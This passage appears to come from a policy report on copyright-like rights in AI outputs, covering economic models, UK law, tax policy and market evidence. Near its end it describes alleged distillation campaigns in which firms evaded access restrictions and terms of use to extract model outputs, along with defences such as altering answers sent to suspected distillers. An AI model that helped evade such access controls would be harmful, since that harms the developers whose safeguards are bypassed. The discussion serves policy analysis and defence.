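Here X₁ and X₂ are the model's quality before and after training, Q is the number of good hand-made works per creator, and k measures how efficiently the developer uses them. With the paper's value of 5 for k, an initial quality of 0.6 rises to 0.95 when protection strength is 0.3, because creators make 420 good works by hand per 1,000 people. At a strength of 0.6 they make 311, and quality rises to 0.92. At full protection they make none, and quality stays at 0.6. Most of the loss in quality therefore comes when hand work nearly disappears, and a moderate right would do little harm in this example.

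Paying for training data can offset the loss. If the developer pays a fee f for each good hand-made work and buys all of them, working by hand earns (β + f)x − c_H. In the example, a fee of 0.2 raises the share of creators who work by hand from 39% to 55% at a protection strength of 0.6, and from zero to 27% at full protection. If the fee is very high, the developer stops buying data and creators receive nothing. In Yang and Zhang's simulations with a moderate fee, model quality first rises and then falls as protection gets stronger.

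Many American legal scholars expect US courts to treat most AI training as fair use, which would mean developers need no permission and pay no fee. Yang and Zhang conclude that in this case a government seeking the fastest AI progress should give outputs as little protection as it can. Elmahjub notes that an output right gives the user a monopoly but sends no money to the people whose works trained the model, so it would not by itself make up for the lack of a training fee.

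### How well the assumptions fit practice in 2026

In Yang and Zhang's model, competition forces the developer to charge users only enough to cover its costs. Several firms compete for users of the leading models in 2026, so this assumption is plausible for now, but the result is sensitive to it. At a protection strength of 0.6, a tool price of 0.1 would cut the share of creators using AI from 61% to 20%. A developer with few rivals might charge that much, and would then take some of the income that the right was meant to give users. Automation would be lower than in the basic example, and the developer would earn more.

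Market power matters at least as much when developers buy training data. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a powerful AI firm that sets the price for human work before creators decide how much effort to put in. Even with strong property rights, the firm pays too little for creators to put in the optimal effort. It underpays highly original creators the most, because it prefers more typical work. A fee that creators negotiate individually may therefore do less than the worked example suggests. The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays more for original work, but assumes that the intermediary knows what each contribution is worth.

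American courts have not settled whether developers must pay for the works they train on. Dai and colleagues describe two rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court held that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use but that copying books from pirate websites was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found fair use even though Meta had used pirated books, but stressed that better evidence might have changed the outcome. Some developers pay anyway, and Yang and Zhang list deals between OpenAI and the Associated Press and between Google and Reddit. The true fee therefore lies between zero and a full market price, and varies by the kind of work.

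Payment can also leave human creators with fewer customers. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells creators' work alongside AI images trained on it. Without payment for training data, creators leave if they sell too little, and the platform loses their data, so it prices their work low enough to keep it selling. If creators receive a share of the AI revenue, they stay even without sales. The platform then raises the price of their work, and the weaker creator loses all sales to AI. The AI model's quality and price are the same in both cases. Creators earn more and buyers are worse off. This does not contradict Yang and Zhang, because the displaced creator keeps producing, though the work is used only as training data. The result depends on the platform needing fresh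 material from the creators it displaces.

The assumption that only human work improves models fits some fields much better than others. Developers now improve models for mathematics and code partly by having them attempt problems whose solutions a computer can check, and partly by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Models have continued to improve at programming even though AI writes most of the new code at companies such as Google. Yang and Zhang say their results hold as long as human work is more valuable for training than AI work, and acknowledge that they leave out what developers learn from users' reactions.

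Human work probably matters more in fiction, music and pictures, because they have no automatic test of quality. Liang and Lu show mathematically that if creators keep producing works that differ greatly from everything before them, some AI outputs will always depend on particular human works, however large the training set. If new works mostly resemble old ones, that dependence fades. They cite studies finding that a few successes account for most film income and most citations of academic papers, which is some reason to expect original work to keep its value.

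Even new human work may become less useful for training AI models, because people increasingly make it with AI. Dai and colleagues find that creators rely more on a model when it is good, so their works become more alike and the next model learns less from them. This could happen without any right in AI outputs, and a right that made AI work more profitable would add to the effect. The leading models have not declined in this way so far, but the mechanism is slow. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate the size of the effect.

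### A right compared with a tax break for machines

An output right is in effect a subsidy to people who use machines to make copyable works. In the worked example of 1,000 creators, raising protection strength from 0.3 to 0.6 gives an AI user with a skill of 0.5 an extra 0.132 per work, which is more than the 0.1 the work costs to make. A government could have the same effect on that user's choice by paying the 0.132 in cash, but taxpayers would bear the cost instead of buyers.

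The US tax system already favours machines over labour, according to *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). The paper estimates that labour is taxed at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reforms of 2017. About half the fall came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) reports that a 2025 law restored the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment, and the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours lower taxes on investment, says the law made this permanent.

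Taxing labor more heavily than machines can lead to too much automation. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 to do a task, of which $30 is tax, and a machine costs $95, of which $2 is tax. The firm saves $5 by using the machine. But the machine uses up $93 of real resources, while the worker would have done the job for $70. Unless the worker finds something better to do, society is $23 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that automating tasks that are barely profitable to automate raises productivity only a little but still displaces workers.

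The best taxes in their model would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Those rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. If the existing taxes had to stay, the best addition would be a tax of about 10% on automation, so that firms automated a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than that. This would raise employment by 1.14%. An output right would instead encourage automation, which the tax system already favours.

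The reward from an output right depends on sales, while the tax break depends on what the company spent. Deducting the whole $600 cost of an AI-written program saves a company $126 at the 21% federal corporate rate. Exclusivity could add $90,000 if the head start alone brought in $10,000. For a $100,000 warehouse robot, the deduction saves $21,000, and an output right is worth nothing because the robot produces nothing to copy. Exclusivity has the advantage of rewarding only works that people want to buy, while a tax deduction also rewards machines that turn out to be useless. But because exclusivity doesn't take cost into account, it gives the most to popular works that were cheap to make.

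De Rassenfosse and colleagues argue that intellectual property should ideally be neutral between hiring people and using machines. The worked example supports this. At a protection strength of 0.6, a creator with a skill of 0.61 earns the same by hand as with AI. After costs, however, the hand-made work is worth 0.31 to society and the AI-made work 0.51. The creator has no financial reason to choose the more valuable option because AI users keep a smaller share of the value they create. Equal protection for both kinds of work would remove this distortion.

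The answer depends on what other distortions the economy has. Yang and Zhang's model has no taxes and no unemployment, so protecting human and AI output equally gives the right balance between people and machines. If taxes already favour machines, weaker protection for their output may partly correct the bias. The correction would be imprecise, because it would raise the cost of AI only for works that can be copied, and many of the people affected are freelancers, who are taxed differently from employees.

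Acemoglu and colleagues' case against automating no longer holds if firms have been waiting for a technology and make large savings as soon as it becomes available. AI can produce such savings, for example when a system writes a $60,000 program for $600. Firms would automate that task without a property right in the output, though, so what matters for policy is the value of the additional tasks that the right would lead them to automate.

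Critics dispute the claim that the tax system favours machines. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that American tax law favours capital compared with an income tax but penalises it compared with a consumption tax. Robots also contain the work of engineers, whose pay is often taxed more heavily than that of the workers the robots replace. The Tax Foundation objects that the claim ignores what people do after a machine takes over a task, for example what cashiers did after self-checkout arrived. These objections weaken the case for using an output right, or the refusal of one, to balance the tax system, but they do not affect the fixed-cost argument, which does not depend on taxes.

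### Outputs that nobody would copy

A property right in an AI output matters only when someone could profit by copying the output. Nobody can resell a journey in a self-driving taxi, or a customer-service system's answer to one person's question about one order. Firms decide whether to automate such work by comparing wages with the cost of machines, and exclusivity over the output does not affect the decision.

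An output right is also worth less for most work that firms do for themselves. A bank that uses AI to write a risk report or check its accounts has no plan to sell copies and can keep the results secret. Companies such as Google run much of their code on their own servers, where rivals cannot easily copy it. Rivals can more easily copy code in products that customers install, so an output right could be worth more there.

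De Rassenfosse and colleagues think that charging for access to a model may give its developer enough reason to build it even if the outputs have no protection. The right also doesn't apply to customers who generate a picture or a bedtime story for their own use, since they never offer it for sale. Yang and Zhang leave these customers out of their model. If many people started generating their own entertainment instead of buying it, human creators would lose income whether or not the law protected AI outputs.

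The right would therefore mainly affect markets for works sold in copies, such as stock pictures, music, books, games and packaged software. It would affect illustrators and composers much more than drivers or call-centre workers, whose jobs depend on wages, taxes and the cost of the machines that could replace them.

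## Prices, output and adoption under existing law on AI works

Sellers of pictures, books and music have dealt with large amounts of AI material for several years, mostly without a property right in AI outputs. Britain has had a kind of output right since 1988. Evidence from both settings can be compared with the theory, but nearly all of it comes from periods when the law did not change, so it shows more about outcomes under a given rule than about the effects of adopting a new one.

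### Britain's right in computer-generated works

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gave copyright to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years from creation. For works made with a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The term is twice as long as Ukraine's, and ownership is clearer.

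Lord Young of Graffham, then trade secretary, told Parliament that the aim was to let investment in AI "be made with confidence". Ministers also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to a problem). These were difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s. The government now doubts that this reasoning still holds, because AI systems can produce such works cheaply in large quantities and the database right probably covers compilations such as weather data.

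The government consulted on the protection between December 2024 and February 2025 and reported in March 2026. It found little evidence that anyone uses section 9(3) or that it has a significant economic effect. Of the online respondents to these questions, 78% opposed keeping the protection. Few AI companies gave detailed views, and OpenAI said it would be unaffected because it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs. The government proposes to remove the protection unless evidence of its value appears. AI-assisted works would keep ordinary copyright.

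The 78% reflects the opinions of the people who replied and is weak evidence of anything else. Most of the 11,520 responses to the consultation came from copyright owners and the creative industries, many of them based on template letters, and fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works. Only 34% answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected a negative effect. In their written answers they most often said that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Some respondents suggested a shorter term, generally between two and ten years.

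The lack of evidence that anyone uses the right is more informative, but legal doubt may explain part of it. Section 9(3) covers only original works, and courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting personal choices. A work without a human author seems unlikely to meet that test. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to hold that the section can never apply, but no case has settled this. A publisher deciding whether to replace an illustrator with a model could not rely much on the right. Like the database right, it is not registered, so there are no records to count. Firms that valued the right could still have pointed to licences or lawsuits that depended on it, but the consultation produced little such evidence.

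The government also observes that the United States and China have more AI investment than Britain, although neither has an equivalent right. This is weak evidence that such a right matters little. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment, reports that developers cite British copyright law on training data as a barrier to investment. Most training of the leading models takes place in countries such as the United States, where developers argue that they need no licences, and the government knows of no such training in British data centres. Britain's AI sector is nonetheless the third largest in the world. China is also a poor example of a country without protection, because several of its courts have found copyright in pictures made by prompting. Yang and Zhang report that the presiding judge in one of the cases defended protection as a way to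 encourage AI use and so drive investment.

The British right usually belongs to the person who prompts the model, so it would encourage investment mainly by making AI tools more valuable to their users. A London publisher with copyright in its AI pictures might pay more for an image generator, but the extra money would go to the developer, who may well be in California. Firms with headquarters outside Britain earned 52% of the British AI sector's revenue in 2024. Much of any effect on investment would therefore fall outside Britain and would not show up in a comparison of national totals.

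An effect on automation is more likely to show up in the share of British firms that use some form of AI. That share rose from 16% in January 2025 to 25% in January 2026. The law was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the rise, though it could have affected the share in each year.

Removing section 9(3) would be a better test of how protection affects firms' use of AI than keeping it has been. AI-generated text and pictures with no human author would lose protection, while AI-generated sound recordings and films would keep it under separate rules. Researchers could then check whether British firms' use of AI pictures fell relative to their use of AI music. Removal would require legislation, and in March the government set no date for it.

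### A 32% fall in the price of AI art

The most direct estimate of what copyright protection is worth comes from online freelance markets. *AI art in the gig economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, *Decision Support Systems*, 2025) found that prices fell by 32% after the 2023 US ruling against copyright in AI-generated art. This is the figure that Yang and Zhang cite.

Yang and Zhang do not report how the number of projects changed, which would be the best clue to why the price fell. The price should have fallen if the ruling made clients value AI art less, if more sellers entered the market with better tools, or if both happened. The number of projects should have fallen in the first case and risen in the second.

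AI tools probably played some part. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) studies the leak of NovelAI, an image generator that made anime-style pictures in seconds. Before the leak, Chinese artists had been largely insulated from such tools. Afterward, prices fell while orders and revenue rose, although no court had ruled on copyright. In the United States, OpenAI added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, about two months after the ruling, so many clients could soon make pictures themselves.

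Demand for human designers had also begun to fall before the ruling. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job listings on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Demand for graphic designers and 3D modellers fell by 17% after image generators such as Midjourney became available. Using human artists as a control group would remove any price trend that human and AI art shared, but not the effect of better image generators, which probably lower the price of AI art most.

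The ruling also changed less than the price fall might suggest. On 18 August 2023 a district court in Washington decided Thaler's case, holding that copyright does not protect a work made "absent any guiding human hand", according to the law firm Goodwin (2023). The judge upheld the Copyright Office's existing position. Website Planet quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, as saying that the decision "changes absolutely nothing". A freelancer who selected, edited and combined AI pictures could still claim copyright in that contribution.

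Any effect of the ruling on prices therefore probably came from clients learning about a rule that already existed. This is plausible because the ruling received wide publicity. Five days after it, the freelance platform Fiverr (2023) announced that its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, supported the ruling and regarded human involvement as the source of originality. Fiverr earns money from selling freelancers' work, so it had a financial interest in promoting this view.

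An output right would also have effects through buyers' beliefs about ownership. If many clients had assumed they would own AI art and then learned they wouldn't, the 32% would be a rough measure of what ownership was worth to them. If they thought the ruling covered all art made with AI, including pictures that people had edited heavily, the figure would be too high. It also comes from commissions, where clients often want a picture that competitors can't use, so it probably overstates the value of copyright in markets where buyers don't expect exclusivity.

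Freelancers give other causes for falling prices. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh. Sajjad Hossain, a student who had worked in graphic design, described an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. Designers now charge one to three dollars. Hossain blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, then template services such as Canva, and AI. Another freelancer met clients who justified a lower offer by saying they could do the job themselves with AI. That threat works even if the client never carries it out, and whether or not the AI version would have copyright.

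### Stock pictures

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, provide the best-controlled evidence on what happens when AI-generated work enters a market. They studied one of the largest stock-image platforms, which began accepting AI images in December 2022 as long as sellers labelled them. They treated each search keyword as a market. For legal reasons, the platform excluded AI images from a large group of markets in which pictures show brand names, and Goldberg and Lam used these as the control group in a difference-in-differences comparison. The sample covers 3.2 million images from about 62,000 artists, according to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win*.

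After AI images arrived, the number of sellers active each month rose by 88%, the number of new images by about 78%, and sales by 39%. Variety increased by 28 to 35%, depending on the measure, and a proxy for the quality of new images rose by about 2%. Among sellers who did not use AI, about 23% left the market and image sales fell substantially.

Under American law, pictures generated from prompts alone have no copyright, yet sellers produced them in large numbers and customers bought them. Customers lose little from the lack of copyright, because other subscribers can normally license the same stock picture even when it is copyrighted. They pay for a searchable collection that the platform has checked for legal and technical problems, which nobody can get by copying a single picture from a customer's website.

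The platform charges the same price for every image, pays image makers 33% of the net price of each licence, and did not change its pricing. AI sellers therefore could not undercut photographers, and competition affected only how many pictures each side made and sold. If prices had been flexible, photographers might have stayed in the market but earned less per picture.

The comparison may exaggerate the fall in non-AI production. Artists sell in several markets at once, so photographers who lost sales to AI may have moved into the brand-name markets that served as the control group. The study measures the effect of a platform's decision to admit AI images while copyright law stayed the same, so it cannot show how many more AI images sellers would make if they could own them.

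Pictures of recognisable people require a signed release from the person shown, and human and AI work both survived in those markets. Photographers lost more ground in markets for pictures without people, and AI took over almost all production in small niche markets. The release requirement may therefore have protected photographers of people, although the lack of copyright in AI images did not protect photographers in other markets.

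### Self-published novels

Unlike stock pictures, books sell as separate titles, and a copier could sell an exact duplicate. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They tracked the novels' sales until June 2026 using a major publisher's records. Books that the software judged to be more than 25% AI-written made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue. Their share of sales rose over time from near zero to about 20%.

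Most AI-heavy books sell little, but a few sell very well. The most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. Of 385 authors who released more AI-heavy books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI has changed the market more through the number of books than through their quality.

The number of books in the sample grew 38-fold and quarterly revenue grew about ninefold. These figures overstate growth because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even at a constant rate of release. Revenue from a book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale is a more reliable measure. Between 2023 and 2025, it fell in seven of eight genres for books with no detected AI text, so the decline was not simply a result of weak AI books lowering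 the average.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where revenue for books without AI text rose by 35%. This pattern is consistent with competition from AI, but the study is observational, and other differences between genres could contribute. The study also relies on detection software, which can mistake human writing for AI text.

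US copyright does not cover text that a model wrote without a person's creative control. But none of the books in the sample disclosed whether they contained AI text, and the Copyright Office relies on applicants to declare it. Anyone who wanted to reprint one of these novels legally without permission would have to guess which chapters a model had written, and a wrong guess would infringe copyright.

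An undisclosed AI novel may therefore get nearly as much protection in practice as a human one. This makes the book evidence a weaker test of whether people will produce works without exclusive rights, because the authors may have expected their books to pass as human-written. But they still had no legal certainty, and they had little to lose if a claim failed, since a model can write a book at almost no cost.

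### Music

Music has the most AI material relative to human work. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer reported, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3% of listening. Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations, which may lower that share. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of these tracks were fraudulent.

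Fraud explains much of the gap between uploads and real listening. Fraudsters earn royalties by setting up automated accounts to play their tracks. A property right in the tracks would barely affect this fraud, because it matters little whether others may copy them, but better detection of fake listeners could end it.

Music also has some legal protection. British copyright covers sound recordings, films and broadcasts to reward their producers' investment, and it requires no creativity. A recording of birdsong or one generated by an AI system therefore has much the same protection as a recording of a band. EU law also requires member states to protect recordings, though the protection differs between countries. The right covers only the recording, not the tune, so a rival could not copy the file but could perform and record the same melody, unless copyright in the composition prevented it.

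AI music in Britain already has something like the thin right that Bonadio and colleagues propose, but with a longer term. Researchers cannot tell from the large number of uploads whether the right encouraged them, because there are no comparable figures for countries that do not protect machine-made recordings, and streaming services accept tracks from everywhere.

### Does the lack of copyright protect jobs?

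In *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain*, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argues that the lack of copyright in AI works is a victory for labour. Media companies depend on being able to stop others from copying their products, so if only human work can have copyright, a company that wants to own what it sells has to keep paying people to make it.

The strength of this reason depends on how much the company would lose from copying. Suppose a publisher can pay an illustrator $2,000 for a picture or generate one for $20. If the picture is for the cover of a novel, copyright still protects the text, so a copier could take only the picture. If the publisher expects to lose $100 that way, it saves $1,880 by using AI. If the picture is of a cartoon character that may appear in sequels and on toys, suppose there is a 10% chance that rivals' copies would cost the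 publisher $50,000. The expected loss is then $5,000, so the illustrator is cheaper. An output right would remove that loss and make AI cheaper.

The protection therefore seems likely to help writers and designers of valuable characters more than people who produce backgrounds, covers or stock pictures. Companies can also reduce the risk by generating a draft and hiring someone to rework it. Ordinary copyright would then cover the person's changes, but the job would be smaller and probably worse paid. Lamia Siddiqua, one of the Bangladeshi designers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, described clients who generate an idea with AI and send it to a human as a brief to redo.

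Film and television companies have their own rules on AI. In 2025 Netflix told its production partners that AI material in a finished title might need written approval, and that they should not use AI to replace union-covered work without consent. Ownership may be one reason for this caution, but the guidance also addressed the risk of imitating other people's copyrighted work and the security of production data. Those concerns would remain even if AI output could be copyrighted.

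Contracts can protect jobs more directly. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, largely over AI, as Goldberg and Lam note. The agreement that ended the strike said AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a studio could not use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. It also barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. These terms would have held even if studios could own AI outputs. But a studio that can't own an AI script gives up less by agreeing to them, so the lack of copyright may have made them easier for the union to win.

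Most illustrators and freelance designers have no such agreement, and evidence from their markets does not suggest that the lack of copyright in AI images has helped them much. Photographers left the stock platform and demand for freelance designers fell while American law denied copyright to purely AI-generated pictures. The losses might have been larger without that rule, but nobody has measured by how much. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, however, finds little evidence that artists' earnings fell through 2023, though employment grew more slowly that year in the more exposed artistic occupations in some versions of the analysis. The difference may arise because freelance listings respond to new tools faster than the earnings of artists as a whole.

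Doctorow argues in *Rewriting copyright law to combat AI won't protect creators* that a new law requiring permission to train models would not get creative workers paid, but that labour law might. Parker and Goldenfein (2025) likewise argue in *Labor not property* that money from AI companies can reach artists by means other than property rights. People who support denying protection to AI output can therefore accept that this is a modest safeguard and still oppose giving it up.

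### Which buyers hold back

The fall in prices for commissioned AI art is the clearest sign of reluctance among buyers, though copyright may explain only part of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that in 2026 the publisher Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* after outside analysts concluded that AI had written most of it. That is only one book, and a publisher may fear embarrassment as much as weak copyright. In the British consultation, a very small number of respondents warned that AI systems might be less appealing if users could not protect the results.

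Elsewhere, buyers have shown little reluctance about AI. Customers bought labelled AI images from the stock platform in large numbers. Readers bought novels that relied heavily on AI, though many may not have known this because it was not disclosed. Clients use AI to negotiate and to start work that they later pay someone to finish. Faisal Chowdhury, another of the Bangladeshi freelancers, said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI before they get stuck.

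Much of the difference comes from whether customers need exclusivity. A company that commissions a mascot wants to stop others from using it, while a journalist who needs a picture of a petrol station, or a reader who wants another romance novel, has no reason to. Reputation, labelling and quality also matter, and could lower demand for AI work even where the law protected it.

Creators have therefore had a strong incentive to automate, even without a property right in AI outputs, wherever AI greatly reduced production costs and buyers did not need exclusivity. Such a right would strengthen that incentive mainly in commissioned art, character design, scripts and similar work. If the 32% fall in AI art prices came entirely from the loss of expected protection, restoring that protection would raise prices by about 47%, from 68% of their earlier level back to 100%. In the earlier worked example,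 raising protection strength by about the same proportion, from 0.41 to 0.6, raises the share of creators who use AI from about 46% to 61%. This is closer to an upper bound than a forecast, since better tools and new sellers probably caused some of the fall in prices.

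## Contracts, distillation and concentration among AI developers

An output right would affect the firms that build AI models as well as the people who sell pictures and books made with them. It could concentrate the market if developers came to own what their customers generate, stopped rivals from training on it, or filled whole fields with claims that small firms must search and license. But exclusive rights have also helped young firms raise money and sell ideas. Nobody has measured any of these effects for an output right, so the conclusions here are inferred from current contracts, a dispute between American and Chinese developers, and studies of patents.

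### Who owns the output now

Most AI companies leave ownership of the output with their customers. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, collected the terms of 86 AI tools between January and May 2025. The user owns any copyright in the output under 57 sets of terms, and the provider owns it under four. Another 21 do not address whether the user owns it, and four make ownership depend on whether the user pays. For example, Leonardo, an image generator, lets paying subscribers keep ownership but takes it from everyone else.

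A law that named the developer as first owner would reverse this starting point, but developers could still assign outputs to users by contract. A software firm that has AI write its product would not pay for a tool whose maker owned the result, so developers competing for its business would assign the output to the firm. A person who makes birthday cards with a free app has no such bargaining power and little reason to care who owns the cards. If 50 million people each made one picture a day with a free tool, its developer would acquire about 18 billion pictures a year. It could sell almost none of them, but it could object to rivals training on them.

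The 2025 terms are a poor guide to what companies would do if rights in output were valuable. American copyright does not cover most raw output, so a company gives up almost nothing by leaving it to the user. Newman and Sawicki also found that the overwhelming majority of providers may change their terms at any time, while users may not. Their survey left out cloud services and several products that firms buy under private contracts, so its findings apply more to consumers and small businesses than to large customers, who can probably negotiate.

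The provider would still have an advantage over its rivals if users owned their output. Under 54 of the 86 sets of terms, the provider receives a non-exclusive licence, which lets it use the output without stopping others from doing so. Half of those licences cover service to other customers, 19 cover any business activity and seven have no stated limit. The licence is worth little at present because anybody may copy an unprotected picture from the user's website. Under user ownership, a rival would need each user's permission, which the provider would already have. If its licence were broad enough, the provider could train its next model on a collection closed to competitors.

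### What terms of use can stop

Most developers forbid distillation in their terms of use. OpenAI and Google do not let users build competing models with their services, and Microsoft does not let them use data from its AI services to improve any other AI service. Meta applied a similar ban to Llama 2 and dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their weights, the billions of numbers that determine their answers.

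Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce such bans. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but no developer had sued for damages or an injunction.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers on a public website, a competitor can collect and train on them without having accepted the developer's terms. Copies of open-weight models also circulate on sites where users can download them without accepting any terms. In 2024 a federal court rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data, a company that collects web data, had broken its terms by copying public Facebook and Instagram pages, because Bright Data could read them without logging in.

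Even a competitor who agreed to the terms may escape liability. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Appeals courts disagree about how far this rule applies to contracts. The Seventh Circuit held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. But in 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law overrode a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which did not own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms.

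Henderson and Lemley regard distillation as almost exactly the same situation, since a developer that does not own its model's answers would be using a contract to control who copies them. They also cite a 2024 decision against the social network X by William Alsup, a federal judge in California. Alsup found that X was trying to use its terms of service to create a private copyright system that would take away other people's fair use of posts X did not own.

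An output right would remove both weaknesses for a developer that owned the output. The developer could sue a copier directly, even one that had agreed to nothing, and its licences would cover legally recognised property. Some licence conditions might still be unenforceable, because American courts refuse to enforce a copyright whose owner uses it to suppress competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the copyright owner lost because its software licence barred customers from competing with it for 99 years. A legislature would have to decide whether the same limit applied to the new right.

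If users owned the output instead, a rival could ask them for permission to train on it. A developer could prevent this by requiring customers to give it their right to stop others from training on the output. Ordinary customers never train models, so they would lose nothing they valued and few would switch to another tool. Competition for customers would probably protect a software firm's ownership of its code, but it would do much less to keep outputs available for training. This is a prediction, since nobody has yet written such contracts, but the clause would only extend the bans that most developers already impose. A legislature could prevent such clauses by making this right non-transferable.

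### The accusations against six Chinese firms

The largest dispute over distillation is about access to models and has not involved property rights in outputs. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide the customer's identity and location. The agencies describe distillation itself as legitimate and useful. They object that the firms gained access by evading restrictions and breaking terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

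The advisory came two months after a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its model Kimi K3 (CyberScoop, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models they list as its sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. For Moonshot they list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. These problems make the advisory weak evidence of how much copying contributed to any particular Chinese model, though the campaigns may still have happened. The agencies say that distillation made development much faster and cheaper, but not by how much. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

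Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill on distillation attacks, estimates that foreign developers can stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). He did not explain where the estimate came from.

The American response has so far relied on technical defences. The agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that Anthropic had added its own barriers by mid-October. By then, the government had not responded to the allegations by adding any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

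A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go further. It defines a "model extraction attack" as drawing out a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The attacker must have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically prohibit such training. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says it would create a public list of attackers and make them eligible for the Entity List and financial sanctions. A House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to the bill tracker The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

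The bill would supply some of the enforcement that contracts lack, because breaking a company's terms could lead to government sanctions. But it covers only foreign firms, and its definition refers to querying a closed model, so it does not appear to cover a developer that trains on answers somebody else has already posted. Harrigan's milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation by firms from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. CyberScoop notes that the institute would first have to distinguish distillation attacks from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop.

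A property right would probably add little protection against the six accused firms. According to the agencies, the firms already ignore the terms of use, and American intellectual property law generally does not cover copying done abroad. The right would mainly affect law-abiding developers in the countries that adopted it, including small American ones.

### An open-weight developer that trains on found answers

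Researchers have published large collections of chatbot conversations, including WildChat, which contains a million exchanges with ChatGPT. Suppose a ten-person company in Boston trains a small accounting model on a similar collection contributed by 50,000 users and releases the weights for anyone to download.

Under current American law the company is in a fairly strong position, because most of the chatbot's answers have no copyright and the company never agreed to the chatbot's terms. The users' questions are a greater risk, since copyright can cover the longer and more original ones.

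If users held an output right, the company would need permission from 50,000 people. Finding and paying them at $20 each would cost $1 million, and many would never reply. If the chatbot's developer held the right, the company would need permission only from the developer, but the developer would be a competitor and could refuse.

The thin right that Bonadio and colleagues propose would not avoid this problem. It stops only literal copying, but anyone who assembles a training set copies each answer word for word. Their three-year term would not help much either, because it would cover most of the period in which distillation is worthwhile. By the time it expired, the answers would come from a model several generations old. The proposal would need an explicit exception for training to leave the Boston company in its current position.

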